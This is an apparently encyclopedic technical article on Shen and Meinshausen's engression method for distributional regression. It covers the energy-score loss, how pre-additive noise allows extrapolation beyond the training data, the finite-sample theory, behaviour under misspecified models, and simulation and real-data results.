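# Engression: Shen and Meinshausen's method for extrapolating with distributional regression

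## Predicting outside the training data, and how engression is fitted

Engression is a method for regression, the statistical prediction of one quantity from others. Shen and Meinshausen of ETH Zürich proposed it in *Engression* (2023) to keep nonlinear predictions reliable for some distance beyond the range of the data. While ordinary regression estimates a single number for each prediction, usually an average, engression estimates a whole probability distribution, using a neural network that takes random noise as one of its inputs.

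### Covariates, support and extrapolation

Regression uses covariates, X, to predict an outcome, Y. For example, X could be the concentration of hydrocarbons in city air and Y the concentration of nitrogen oxides. Nitrogen oxide readings vary among hours with the same hydrocarbon reading, so for each value x there is a conditional distribution of Y given X = x. The conditional mean is the average of that distribution, and the conditional median is the value with half of the outcomes below it. More generally, the outcome lies below the conditional α-quantile with probability α, so the median is the 0.5-quantile.

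Most regression methods estimate one of these numbers. L2 regression, or least squares, minimises E[(Y − f(X))²] over functions f, which gives the conditional mean. L1 regression minimises E|Y − f(X)| and gives the conditional median. Quantile regression weights the absolute error by α when the forecast is too low and by 1 − α when it is too high, which gives the conditional α-quantile.

The training support is the set of covariate values that the training distribution can produce, and x_max denotes its upper end. Predicting Y at covariate values outside this set is called out-of-support prediction, or extrapolation. It is an extreme case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of X changes between training and use while the distribution of Y given X stays the same. If polluted hours become more frequent, giving them more weight in training can help because the data still contain examples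 of every relevant x, but if pollution rises above anything on record, there are no examples to reweight. *Distributional Learning* (Shen, 2024) mentions forecasts of how species will respond to climate change as an example of out-of-support prediction.

Training error is an average over covariate values inside the support of the training data, so two functions that agree there have the same training error, however much they differ elsewhere. More data from the same distribution will not distinguish them. A model's predictions outside the support therefore depend on the form of the model and, for some models, on arbitrary details of how they are fitted.

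Shen and Meinshausen illustrate this with a cubic curve and training data on [0, 2]. They compare engression with a linear quantile regression, a quantile regression forest (a large collection of decision trees) and a neural network with two layers and 100 hidden neurons. The cubic in their simulations is x³/3, which lets us roughly estimate how large the failures are.

A linear model extrapolates along its fitted line. The least-squares line through x³/3 on [0, 2] has a slope of 1.2 and reaches only about 4.3 at x = 4, where the curve's value is 21.3. A decision tree splits the range of X into intervals and predicts a constant on each, so every x beyond the last split gets the same prediction. A random forest averages many such trees, so its prediction also stays constant beyond the last split. At x = 4 it predicts about the same value as at the edge of the data, near 2.7.

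The neural network follows the curve almost perfectly on [0, 2], but its predictions outside that interval are close to arbitrary. This is the most awkward of the three failures, because a good fit inside the support doesn't reveal it. On the air-quality data, Shen and Meinshausen trained networks by L2 regression on the quarter of the observations with the lowest hydrocarbon readings. They varied the depth from three to nine layers and trained each architecture from ten random starting points. The networks' predictions were similar inside the training range and diverged beyond it, more so for deeper networks. Shen and Meinshausen cite 2023 work by Dong and Ma, which showed that two-layer networks can match perfectly on one distribution and differ starkly on a wider one.

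### The generator and the energy loss

An engression model is a generator, a function g(x, ε) that takes a covariate value x and a noise value ε drawn at random from a fixed distribution, such as the uniform on [0, 1] or the standard normal. Drawing ε repeatedly with x fixed produces a sample of simulated outcomes, whose distribution is the model's estimate of the distribution of Y given x. For example, if the outcome at x is normal with mean x² and standard deviation 1, then g(x, ε) = x² + ε with standard normal ε is a correct generator. A correct generator always exists for a one-dimensional outcome, because g(x, ε) can be the ε-quantile of Y given x, with ε uniform on [0, 1]. Fitting aims to find such a function without knowing the distribution of Y given x.

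Engression does this by minimising the energy loss,

E[ |Y − g(X, ε)| − ½ |g(X, ε) − g(X, ε′)| ],

where ε and ε′ are independent noise draws. The first term is the average distance between a real outcome and a simulated one at the same covariate value. If one minimised it alone, every draw would move to the conditional median, the noise would stop mattering, and the result would be L1 regression. The second term is half the average distance between two simulated outcomes. It enters with a minus sign, so spread among the draws lowers the loss.

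A small example shows how the terms balance. Suppose that Y is 0 or 2 with equal chance, whatever the covariate.

| Forecast | Average distance to Y | Half the average distance between draws | Energy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 or 2, equal chance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 or 3, equal chance | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The absolute error alone cannot distinguish the forecast "always 1" from the correct distribution, since both are on average 1 away from the outcome. The second term makes it possible to distinguish them. For a forecast of 1 − s or 1 + s with equal chance, the loss is 1 − s/2 for s up to 1 and s/2 for larger s, so it falls until the forecast has the right width, at s = 1, and rises afterwards. With a factor of 1 instead of one half, the loss would be zero for every s from 1 upwards, and a forecast that is far too wide would do as well as the correct one.

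This holds in general because the energy loss is the negative of the energy score, a measure of forecast quality due to Gneiting and Raftery (2007). The score is strictly proper, meaning that its expected value is highest when the forecast distribution equals the true one and lower for any other forecast. For a one-dimensional outcome, a forecast's expected loss exceeds the minimum by ∫ (F(z) − F\*(z))² dz, where F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below z and F\*(z) is the true probability. The integral is zero only when the two distributions coincide. In the example, the forecast "always 1" has F and F\* differing by ½ from 0 to 2, so the integral is ¼ × 2 = 0.5, which is the gap in the table. The remaining 0.5 of the loss comes from the randomness of Y itself, and no forecast can remove it.

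Proposition 1 of Shen and Meinshausen (2025), the journal version of *Engression*, extends this to regression. If the model class contains a generator whose draws follow the true conditional distribution at every x in the training support, then any generator in the class that minimises the expected energy loss also reproduces that distribution at almost every x in the support. This is because the expected loss is an average over x of losses that each have their minimum at the true distribution, so a generator can minimise the average only by matching the true distribution at almost every x. The result also holds for outcomes with several dimensions.

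The proposition assumes unlimited data and exact minimisation. Shen and Meinshausen argue that with a large enough network the premise about the model class is seldom a problem in practice. This seems fair, but their argument does not cover small samples or an optimiser that stops at a poor solution. The proposition also determines only the distribution of the draws, not the function g. For example, replacing ε with 1 − ε in a generator with uniform noise gives a different function with the same distribution. The proposition guarantees nothing outside the support, where engression needs the further assumption that noise acts on the covariate before the nonlinear function is applied (the pre-additive noise model).

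The theory works equally well with other strictly proper losses, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, on which maximum likelihood is based. Shen and Meinshausen prefer the energy loss mainly because it can be computed from simulated draws alone and adds no settings to tune. In their simulations the alternatives performed comparably overall, but the Kullback–Leibler version did better on two of the four test functions and a kernel-based loss did best on another.

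### Training and prediction

In the experiments, the generator is a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network that alternates linear maps with simple nonlinear functions. The input layer and the intermediate layers each receive their usual input plus a vector of random noise, typically with 100 entries. Shen and Meinshausen use the same architecture without the noise for L1 and L2 regression, so network design does not confound the comparison between the methods.

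Each training step begins with two fresh noise draws for every observation. For observation i, the network runs twice at the covariate value X_i and returns two simulated outcomes, a and b. The observation then contributes

½ |Y_i − a| + ½ |Y_i − b| − ½ |a − b|

to the loss. The program averages these contributions, computes how the average would change with each weight in the network, and adjusts the weights with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Then it discards the noise, draws again and repeats. The simulations ran for 10,000 such steps, the large study on real data for between 500 and 3,000.

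If a and b fall on opposite sides of Y_i, the three terms cancel and the observation contributes zero to the loss. If both fall on the same side, it contributes the distance from Y_i to the nearer draw. A model that is too narrow will often put both draws on the same side. A model that is too wide does this less harmfully near the centre but incurs a large loss when both draws land far out together, which is why the forecast "−1 or 3" came out no better than "always 1". Two draws give only a noisy estimate of the loss at any one step, but the estimate is unbiased, and with new noise at every step the errors tend to average out over the run.

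Prediction also works by simulation. To predict at a new x, one draws many values of ε, passes each through the trained network with x, and treats the results as a sample from the distribution of Y given x. Their average estimates the conditional mean, and their empirical quantiles estimate the median or any other quantile. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles form a 95% prediction interval, but it does not account for error in the fitted network. Because all the quantiles come from one sample, they never cross, unlike those from separately fitted quantile regressions, which sometimes do. Shen and Meinshausen used 512 draws per covariate value in their simulations.

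The manual of the R package, *Engression Modelling* by Shen and Meinshausen (2026), lists defaults that differ from the paper's settings. The noise has 5 dimensions, the learning rate is 0.0001 (the paper's experiments used 0.001 or higher), and each prediction uses 200 draws. Only about five of those draws will fall below the 2.5% quantile, so estimating tail quantiles takes a larger sample. The default "mean" is a trimmed mean that omits some of the most extreme draws. For a strongly skewed outcome, this differs from the conditional mean, so it is better to set the trimming to zero.

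Engression takes little computation for a generative method. A generative adversarial network needs a second network, the discriminator, which is trained against the generator. When Shen and Meinshausen fitted the Kullback–Leibler version this way, they ran ten discriminator steps for every generator step. A diffusion model produces a sample by gradually removing noise over many passes through its network, whereas engression needs only one pass.

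### Versions, software and discrete outcomes

The first version, from July 2023, was titled "Engression: Extrapolation for Nonlinear Regression?", and the name blended "extrapolation" and "nonlinear regression". Engression then meant distributional regression for pre-additive noise models. The 2024 revision, titled "Engression: Extrapolation through the Lens of Distributional Regression", widened the definition to general generators g(x, ε). The pre-additive noise model became a condition under which the method can extrapolate. In slides from November 2024, Shen explains the name as "Energy score regression", which fits the wider definition better. The *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society, Series B* published the article online that month, and it is on pages 653–677 of the 2025 volume.

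Shen and Meinshausen (2023) had version 0.1.4 of the R package on CRAN, the main archive for R, by 22 November 2023, soon after the first version of the paper. Version 0.1.6 dates from April 2026. The R package trains on an ordinary processor and uses the full data set at every step. The Python package can also use a graphics processor and train on small batches, so it is better for large data sets.

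The Python package's PyPI page, *Engression*, lists discrete outcomes as well as continuous ones, and the R manual offers classification as an experimental feature. But the original network suits continuous outcomes, as Shen, Guo and Bach explain in *Generalized Engression Models* (October 2026). The loss still works for discrete outcomes, since the energy score remains strictly proper, as in the example with 0 and 2. The problem is that the generator's output varies continuously with the noise, so it cannot get from 0 to 2 without producing some values in between, which are not possible outcomes.

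Their remedy is the model Y = h(g(X, ε) + σ(X)η). The function h, which they call the link, turns a continuous output into a valid outcome. It takes the sign for a binary outcome, the largest coordinate for a categorical one, the nearest whole number for an ordinal one, and the order of the coordinates for a ranking. For a continuous outcome, h changes nothing and the model is engression as before. A mixed outcome uses a different link for each of its parts.

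When the link has jumps, a tiny change in the network's weights almost never flips a sign, so the gradient of the loss is zero nearly everywhere and gradient descent can't improve the weights. The extra noise η solves this problem. It is normal, with a scale σ(X) that the program learns along with the other parameters. For a binary outcome, the probability of a positive sign becomes Φ(g/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and this probability varies smoothly with g. The program can then estimate the gradient from simulated values of the loss, without differentiating the link.

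The gain is largest when several discrete outcomes depend on one another. Shen and colleagues modelled the presence or absence of 242 species on 1,200 plots of arctic vegetation, holding out half of the plots for testing. The 2²⁴² possible patterns of presence and absence are far too many to treat as categories, and models that handle one species at a time give little information about how many species will share a plot. The extended engression model predicted the joint distribution of the species as well as or better than specialised joint models. One fit took seconds on a graphics processor, compared with minutes to hours for the other joint models.

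## How noise inside the function identifies it beyond the data

Whether engression can predict beyond x_max depends on where noise enters the model.

### Noise before and after the function

The usual regression model is the post-additive noise model, Y = g(X) + η, in which noise η, independent of X, is added to the output of the function g. In the pre-additive noise model, Y = g(X + η), the noise is added to the covariate before g is applied. Shen and Meinshausen also allow a linear term, so that Y = g(X + η) + βX. Most of their theory concerns a single covariate.

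Suppose x_max = 2 and the noise η is uniform on [−0.5, 0.5]. Under the post-additive model, the outcomes at x = 2 all lie within 0.5 of g(2), and no observation depends on g above 2. Under the pre-additive model, an observation at x = 2 with η = 0.5 has the outcome g(2.5). If g is increasing, the outcomes at x = 2 run from g(1.5) to g(2.5), so the data contain values of g at points beyond the support.

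Nobody observes η, so a high outcome at x = 2 could come from a steep function and a little noise or from a flatter function and a lot of noise. Data at a single covariate value cannot distinguish these cases. Other covariate values help because the same noise distribution acts on a different stretch of g there.

If g has an inverse, the pre-additive model without the linear term is an ordinary linear model for a transformed outcome, g⁻¹(Y) = X + η. For example, taking logarithms turns the familiar model Y = exp(X + η) into log Y = X + η. Analysts often choose such a transformation by hand, but engression in effect estimates it. Shen and Meinshausen take the popularity of transformations as a hint that pre-additive models could fit many real data sets.

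### Extrapolation uncertainty

To compare models outside the support, Shen and Meinshausen define the extrapolation uncertainty of a class of functions. At distance δ it is

U(δ) = sup |f(x′) − f̃(x′)|,

where the supremum runs over all points x′ within δ of the support and all pairs f, f̃ in the class that agree everywhere on the support. It measures what remains unknown even with unlimited training data. A class is extrapolable if U(δ) = 0 for every δ.

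Linear functions are extrapolable because two lines that agree at two points agree everywhere. For L-Lipschitz functions, whose slopes stay between −L and L, the uncertainty at distance δ beyond the support is 2Lδ, because one function can rise at slope L from the edge while another falls at slope L. For monotone functions the uncertainty is infinite, because an increasing function can rise arbitrarily fast beyond the support.

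The definition for distributional regression replaces the functions with conditional distributions, and the absolute difference with a statistical distance between them. Two models agree only if they give the same entire distribution of Y at every x in the support. Fewer pairs meet this stricter condition, so the uncertainty can be much smaller.

### Unbounded noise

Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that g is strictly monotone and twice differentiable and that the noise can take arbitrarily large values in both directions. Under these assumptions, the class of pre-additive models is extrapolable, while the class of post-additive models has infinite extrapolation uncertainty. The post-additive result holds because two increasing functions that agree up to x_max give identical distributions on the support when the same noise is added to both, but can differ by any amount beyond it. A post-additive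 class is therefore extrapolable only if its functions' values on the support determine their values beyond it, as with straight lines.

The pre-additive half rests on matching quantiles. Let h(α) be the α-quantile of the noise, with the median h(0.5) set to zero, and let g be increasing. Since g preserves order, the α-quantile of Y at x is g(x + h(α)). If a second model, with function g̃ and noise quantiles h̃, gives the same distributions on the support, then

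g(x + h(α)) = g̃(x + h̃(α)) for every x in the support and every α.

Setting α = 0.5 gives g(x) = g̃(x), so the functions agree on the support. For any other α, if x and x + h(α) both lie in the support, then g̃(x + h(α)) = g(x + h(α)) = g̃(x + h̃(α)). Because g̃ is strictly increasing, h(α) = h̃(α), so the noise distributions agree too. Substituting this into the equation gives g(x + h(α)) = g̃(x + h(α)) even where x + h(α) lies beyond x_max. For noise values larger than the width of the support, the same argument applies on the wider range where the functions now agree. With unbounded noise, repeating it eventually covers the whole real line.

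The linear term βX complicates the proof. Shen and Meinshausen differentiate the equation with respect to x and α, which lets them use the curvature of g to separate it from βX. If g is itself a straight line, the two can't be separated from the data, but every way of dividing the slope between them gives the same predictions. They also prove that a quadratic model with noise both inside and outside the function is extrapolable if both noises are symmetric and unbounded.

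### Bounded noise and its reach

Unbounded noise is an idealisation, since the largest noise value in any sample is finite. Theorem 2 deals with bounded noise, on four premises:

- The noise is symmetric and lies between −η_max and η_max. The identification argument itself needs only a median of zero.
- The training support is the half-line of all values up to x_max. This is a simplification that confines extrapolation to one side.
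- Every g in the model class is strictly monotone and twice differentiable. For the results outside the support, monotonicity between x_max − η_max and x_max + η_max is enough, which in the running example means between 1.5 and 2.5.
- The true model belongs to the class, and its g is nonlinear, with a second derivative that is nonzero almost everywhere.

Engression then recovers β and the noise distribution, and it recovers g at every point up to x_max + η_max. This limit is 2.5 in the running example, and it would be 3 if the noise were uniform on [−1, 1] instead. More noise therefore lets engression recover g further beyond the data, whereas in ordinary regression noise only makes estimation harder.

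The theorem depends mostly on the premise that the model is correct, which also restricts it to engression fitted within the pre-additive class. The network in the experiments receives noise at every layer, so it can represent pre-additive models and many others with the same distributions on the support. The theorem does not determine which of these training will find.

The reach differs between quantiles. For an increasing g, the α-quantile of Y at x is g(x + Q_α(η)) + βx, where Q_α(η) is the α-quantile of the noise. Engression therefore recovers it as long as x + Q_α(η) is at most x_max + η_max. This is Corollary 1, and it gives a reach of η_max − Q_α(η) beyond the support. In the running example:

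| Quantile of Y | Noise quantile | Reach beyond x_max |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| 50% (median) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The guarantee extends the shortest distance beyond the data for high quantiles, because they depend on values of g furthest to the right. The upper end of a 95% prediction interval is the 97.5% quantile, for which the noise quantile is 0.475, so the guarantee for the whole interval ends only 0.025 beyond the data.

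Quantile regression over monotone functions cannot extrapolate at any quantile level, because it learns one curve on the support and nothing determines that curve beyond it. Shen and Meinshausen point out that using a pre-additive model within quantile regression does not change this. The extra information is in how the quantiles relate to one another, and a method that fits one quantile at a time doesn't use it.

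### Why the mean is harder

The conditional mean at x averages g(x + η) over all values of the noise η, including the largest. At x = 2.1, noise above 0.4 puts x + η beyond 2.5, where g is unknown. This happens in one draw out of ten, so engression does not recover the mean exactly even just outside the support.

How much this matters depends on how steep g can be. Suppose that all slopes lie between 0 and L. At x = 2.1, the draws that pass 2.5 do so by 0.05 on average, so two candidate functions can disagree about the mean by at most 0.1 × 0.05 × L = 0.005L. For uniform noise in general, a share δ/(2η_max) of the draws lands in unknown territory, by δ/2 on average. The uncertainty of the mean is therefore Lδ²/(4η_max) for δ up to 2η_max, and L(δ − η_max) from there on. For L2 regression with the same functions it is Lδ. (The factor of 2 in the Lipschitz case disappears because slopes can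 no longer be negative.)

| Distance δ beyond x_max | Median, engression | Mean, engression | L1 or L2 regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.005L | 0.1L |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125L | 0.5L |
| 1 | 0.5L | 0.5L | L |
| 3 | 2.5L | 2.5L | 3L |

Shen and Meinshausen call the difference between the regression column and an engression column the extrapolability gain. The gain never exceeds Lη_max, which is 0.5L here. It equals nearly all of the uncertainty near the data but only a small part of it far away.

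The result for the whole distribution depends on the distance used. With the Wasserstein-1 distance, which averages the gaps between matching quantiles, the uncertainty is the same as for the mean. With the Wasserstein-∞ distance, which takes the largest gap, engression has no advantage over separate quantile regressions, because the highest quantile is not identified beyond the data.

Without a bound on the slope, the uncertainty of the mean is unlimited at every x > x_max. Even if only a tiny share of draws lands beyond 2.5, g could rise steeply enough there to move the average by any amount. The claim that engression can extrapolate monotone functions without a Lipschitz condition therefore holds for the median and other quantiles, as far as the data determine them, but not for the mean, which most users ask for.

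### An example with two covariate values

The finite-sample theory begins with an example that can be worked by hand. Suppose g(u) = u + u², X is either 1 or 2, and the noise range is 0.5. An analyst knows that the model is quadratic and pre-additive with symmetric noise, but not the coefficients or the noise range.

The medians of Y are g(1) = 2 and g(2) = 6. Infinitely many quadratics pass through these two points, namely all curves of the form

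4x − 2 + c(x − 1)(x − 2).

At x = 4 the curve has the value 14 + 6c, so the medians alone don't determine the prediction. L1 regression therefore can't identify c, and neither can L2 regression, given only the two means.

The spread of the outcomes supplies what is missing. At x = 1, X + η runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and Y from 0.75 to 3.75, so the outcome range has a half-width of 1.5. At x = 2, Y runs from 3.75 to 8.75, with a half-width of 2.5. For a quadratic, this half-width is the noise range m times the slope at x. The slopes of the candidate curves at 1 and 2 are 4 − c and 4 + c, which gives

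m(4 − c) = 1.5 and m(4 + c) = 2.5.

The only solution is c = 1 with m = 0.5. The median at x = 4 is therefore 20, the true g(4). Under a pre-additive model, outcomes spread out more where the function is steeper, so the change in spread from x = 1 to x = 2 reveals the curvature.

Extrapolating to x = 4 also depends on assuming that the function is quadratic. Even with data at every x up to 2, Theorem 2 would guarantee the median only up to 2.5. Under the quadratic assumption, knowing the three coefficients is enough to calculate the function's value at any x.

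Shen and Meinshausen state that L2 and quantile regression can have arbitrarily large errors in this setting (Proposition 5). Their proof lets c be any number, but their setup confines the coefficients to a bounded set in which the linear and quadratic coefficients have the same sign. Under that restriction, c would lie between 0 and 4/3 in this example, and the predicted median at x = 4 would lie between 14 and 22. Regression still fails to determine the median, but engression's advantage is smaller than the proposition suggests.

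### Finite samples

Theorem 3 bounds the error of engression in the two-point setting, with n observations at each covariate value and unlimited noise draws. With high probability, the error in the estimated coefficients is at most of order n^(−1/3). The constant in this bound falls as the two covariate values move apart and as the noise range grows. The predicted mean and quantiles converge at the same rate at any fixed x, inside or outside the support, but their constant grows roughly as x² far from the data.

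The cube root comes from converting distributions into quantiles. The integrated squared difference between the fitted and true cumulative distribution functions is of order 1/n. If the density of Y is at least b and one quantile is wrong by τ, this integral is at least b²τ³/3, so τ is at most of order n^(−1/3). The coefficients have the same rate because they can be computed from quantiles, much as in the example. Halving the bound takes eight times the data, compared with four times at the usual parametric rate of n^(−1/2). Shen and Meinshausen note that forcing the fitted median to be quadratic would restore the usual rate here. Whether engression can achieve it more generally is an open problem.

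Theorem 4 drops the quadratic form. It covers pre-additive models without the linear term and a support that is an interval, under three conditions:

- The interval is at least as wide as the largest noise value, so that the step in the proof of matching quantiles always has an x to work with.
- The functions in the class are strictly monotone and share a bound on their slopes.
- The covariate takes values on a grid that becomes finer as the sample grows, while the number of observations at each grid point also grows. (The paper prints the grid spacing as o(m), where m is the number of grid points, but the proof needs it to shrink to zero.)

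The estimated g then converges to the true g at every point the noise can reach from the support, up to x_max + η_max. The estimated noise distribution also converges. Shen and Meinshausen regard the grid as a technical convenience and expect the result to hold for covariates with a continuous density. The slope bound, however, is an extra assumption that Theorem 2 does not make.

Theorem 4 gives no convergence rate, and convergence could be slow near the far end of the reach. If X is uniform on [0, 2] in the running example, X + η exceeds 2 in about 6% of observations and 2.4 in only 0.25%. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 60 observations with information about g beyond the support, but only two or three from beyond 2.4.

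Four groups have derived error rates for engression with neural networks without assuming a pre-additive model. Huang, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Engression and Reverse Markov Engression*, assume that the true generator is a smooth function of the covariates and the noise. Chen, Guo and Shen (2026), in *Error Analysis of Neural-Network-Based Engression*, allow the generator to be a composition of smooth functions that may each depend on only a few inputs, which gives better rates when there are many covariates. Chai, Fan and Gu (2026), in *Neural Generative Distributional Regression*, derive a faster rate for one-dimensional outcomes. They assume that the conditional quantile function is smooth and that Y has a bounded density, which rules out discrete outcomes. Tan, Li and Xue (2026), in *Belted Engression*, also assume a smooth generator and show that the bound improves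 if the number of noise draws per observation grows with the sample size.

The bounds are easiest to compare with one covariate, one noise variable and functions with two derivatives. The table gives the rate at which the expected energy loss approaches its minimum, up to logarithmic factors.

| Analysis | Rate |
|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | n^(−1/3) |
| Chen and colleagues | n^(−1/3) |
| Tan and colleagues, many noise draws | n^(−1/2) |
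| Chai and colleagues | n^(−2/3) |

The first of these rates worsens quickly as inputs are added. With the 100 noise dimensions typical of the original experiments, the exponent in Huang and colleagues' bound would be about −0.02, too close to zero to be informative.

All four analyses average the error over the covariate distribution that produced the training data. A generator that is perfect up to x_max and badly wrong beyond it has zero error by this measure, so the bounds don't cover extrapolation. They could serve as the first step in proving an extrapolation result, since the proof of Theorem 4 also begins by showing that the fitted distributions are close to the true ones on the support. But that proof requires them to be close at every x, including the edge, where the outcomes that carry information about g beyond x_max occur, and the average error can be small even when the fit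 at the edge is poor.

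## What happens when the assumptions fail, and the results on data

The extrapolation guarantees assume that the noise acts on the covariate. Analysts can rarely be sure of this because they don't observe the noise.

### Noise in the wrong place

In the two-point example, the true function was u + u², the median outcomes were 2 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 2, and the outcomes spread out more at x = 2. Now keep the function and the medians but add the noise after the function, so that the outcomes have the same half-width at both points, say 1. The candidate curves through the medians are still 4x − 2 + c(x − 1)(x − 2), with slopes 4 − c and 4 + c. A pre-additive model with noise range m then needs

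m(4 − c) = 1 and m(4 + c) = 1,

which gives c = 0 and m = 0.25. Under a pre-additive model equal spread implies equal slope, so engression fits the line 4x − 2. It predicts a median of 14 at x = 4, where the true value is 20.

Proposition 6 of Shen and Meinshausen generalises this to other quadratics with two covariate values and the same noise at both. The estimated quadratic coefficient goes to zero, and the fit approaches the line through the two medians, with errors in the coefficients of order n^(−1/3) at most. They call the line a useful fallback, since regression on the same data has no unique solution. In this example, though, the line predicts poorly. Their restriction on the coefficients allows values from 14 to 22 at x = 4, and the line gives 14, which is the furthest of these from the truth.

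At the end of their paper, Shen and Meinshausen state the fallback more broadly, for post-additive models whose noise has constant spread, but the proof covers only the two-point quadratic design. It does not extend easily, because a line can pass through any two medians but usually not through three. If the data also include x = 3, where the median is 12, no quadratic pre-additive model has both the right medians and equal spreads. The fit must then compromise between matching the medians and matching the spreads, and it is not guaranteed to be a line.

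Noise whose spread varies with x can cause engression to err in the opposite direction. Suppose the true median is the line 4x − 2, but the noise added to it grows with x and produces the same outcome distributions at x = 1 and x = 2 as in the original, correctly specified example. The data are then identical, so engression again predicts 20 at x = 4, but the correct answer is now 14. Measurement error that grows with the size of the outcome could have this effect, and Proposition 6 doesn't cover it.

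Real data may well contain both kinds of noise. If the original example also has noise of half-width 1 added after the function, the half-widths of the outcomes rise from 1.5 and 2.5 to 2.5 and 3.5. If we fit a purely pre-additive model to these half-widths and ignore a small shift in the medians, we get c = 2/3 and a prediction of 18. As the noise added after the function grows relative to the noise added before it, the fit flattens towards the line.

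A model with a separate term for the outside noise can avoid this bias. Outside noise adds the same amount to the variance of Y at every x, while the contribution of the inside noise depends on the slope, so the two can be distinguished by how the variance changes with x. Shen and Meinshausen's proof that such mixed models are extrapolable covers only quadratic functions. Its last step, which identifies the noise distributions, wrongly treats η and η² as independent. The earlier steps still determine the mean and variance of Y beyond the support.

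Monotonicity matters because the theory relies on matching quantiles, which requires that more noise always moves the outcome in the same direction. Suppose the support ends at 2, the noise lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the function peaks at 2.3 and then falls. At x = 2, a large noise value can give the same outcome as a moderate one. A monotone model cannot represent the fall and at best levels off. The extrapolation result needs monotonicity only near the edge of the support, but part of that region lies beyond x_max, where there are no direct observations. *ANGLE* (2026), which extends engression and its extrapolation theory to angular outcomes, keeps the monotonicity condition for pre-additive models.

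### What the network enforces

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, note that neither their neural network nor the original engression network explicitly enforces all the assumptions of the theory. In the original, the first layer computes Wx + Vε, so each neuron receives its own multiple of x plus its own mixture of the noise variables. Some neurons can have zero weight on the noise and others zero weight on x. The output can then be a function of x plus separate noise, which is a post-additive model. The function also need not be monotone.

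Even a network with one hidden layer can therefore fit data whether the noise is added before or after the nonlinear function. In the equal-spread example, it could reproduce the two outcome distributions with any curve through the medians, and the energy loss would be the same for a straight line as for the other curves. Shen and Meinshausen describe their architecture as essentially the same as the pre-additive class, but only experiments can show which solution training reaches.

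### Simulations

Shen and Meinshausen simulated 20 datasets from each of four pre-additive models with normal noise. They fitted engression, L1 regression and L2 regression to each dataset.

| Name | Function | Training support | Noise standard deviation | Training points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| softplus | log(1 + eˣ) | −2 to 2 | 1 | 50,000 |
| square | x²/2 for positive x, otherwise 0 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 50,000 |
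| cubic | x³/3 | −2 to 2 | 1.1 | 100,000 |
| log | linear up to 2, logarithmic beyond | 0 to 2 | 1 | 100,000 |

The "log" function is the most revealing of the four, because its median is a straight line over the whole support and bends only afterwards. The medians in the training data contain no sign of the bend, so a method can find it only from the distribution around them. (The paper prints the second piece as log x, which would make the function jump at 2. Presumably it should be log(1 + x), which joins the line smoothly.)

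All the methods fitted almost perfectly inside the support. Beyond it, the L1 and L2 networks' estimates varied widely between repetitions, while engression's estimated medians barely varied up to about x = 4 and then diverged. Its estimated means varied somewhat more than the medians, as the theory predicts. In further runs with the square and log functions, engression followed the true curve further when the noise was larger.

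Since normal noise is unbounded, the limit near 4 comes from the finite sample. In the log setting, X + η exceeds 4 in about 420 of the 100,000 observations and exceeds 5 in only about 19. The simulations confirm that training can find the right function when the model is correct and data are plentiful, but many applied data sets are much smaller.

### One covariate at a time on real data

For real data, Shen and Meinshausen took six public data sets: two from climate models, and one each on physical activity and health, gene expression in single cells, births, and air quality. From these they formed 30 pairs of variables and predicted each variable from the other, except that one discrete variable served only as a covariate. This gave 59 tasks. (The paper's main text calls the discrete variable a response, but its description of the data has pregnancy duration in months predicting birth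 weight.)

Shen and Meinshausen cut each task's data at five quantiles of the covariate, from 0.3 to 0.7, and trained on either the smaller or the larger values, giving 590 splits. On each split, they trained three neural methods with 18 combinations of network size, learning rate and training length. This produced 31,860 models, each an aggregate of ten from cross-validation. The table gives the share of splits on which a method's squared error outside the training support exceeded the lowest error of any method by more than 10% or more than 100%.

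| Method | More than 10% above the best | More than double the best |
|---|---|---|
| Engression, average over settings | 35% | 2% |
| Engression, cross-validated settings | 28% | 3% |
| L1 network, average over settings | 86% | 26% |
| L1 network, cross-validated settings | 44% | 9% |
| L2 network, average over settings | 83% | 21% |
| L2 network, cross-validated settings | 56% | 25% |
| Linear quantile regression | 61% | 13% |
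| Linear regression | 54% | 11% |
| Quantile regression forest | 83% | 28% |

Engression was rarely far from the best method, even with badly chosen settings. Its lead over L1 regression is smaller in the rows with cross-validated settings, which are closer to what a careful user would choose. Cross-validation compares settings on held-out data from inside the support, so it is an unreliable guide to how well they extrapolate. For L2 regression, cross-validation slightly raised the share of splits with more than double the lowest error.

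Linear methods often came second, and Shen and Meinshausen suggest that many of the relationships are close to linear outside the training range. If so, part of engression's success could come from continuing its curves smoothly, without recovering any hidden curvature from the noise, but the table does not show whether this is the case.

Running pairs in both directions was meant to test robustness to a wrong model. If Y = g(X + η) with g invertible, then X = g⁻¹(Y) − η. Here the noise is added after the function and is generally not independent of Y. So unless the relationship is linear, the pre-additive model fails in at least one direction. Engression's good overall results must therefore include many tasks where the model is wrong, which is evidence of robustness. This evidence is limited because the table doesn't report the two directions separately, and the model may be only slightly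 wrong on those tasks.

There is also less independent evidence than the number of splits implies. Each task contributes ten overlapping splits, and 13 of the 30 pairs come from the one air-quality data set. The single-cell data contribute six pairs of genes, chosen because their correlations were the highest. The percentages describe these six data sets well but are a weak basis for estimating how often engression would fail on a new one.

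### Several covariates and prediction intervals

In a smaller set of experiments, Shen and Meinshausen used several covariates. They predicted one air pollutant from four other pollutants and three weather variables, and physical activity from sedentary time, body mass index and age. They split the data at the median of one covariate. The L2 network always had the lowest training error but extrapolated unreliably, while engression often had a lower test error than both the network and linear regression. In one experiment, they predicted carbon monoxide and split on hydrocarbons. Engression had a much lower test error even though the relationship between the two pollutants was nearly linear. They attribute this to nonlinear effects of the other covariates. Their extrapolation theorems do not cover this setting because they concern a single covariate.

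They also compared 95% prediction intervals on three data sets. Inside the support, engression and most of the alternatives covered about 95% of the observations. Outside it, only engression kept good coverage, and the intervals from linear regression, linear quantile regression and quantile forests covered far less than 95%.

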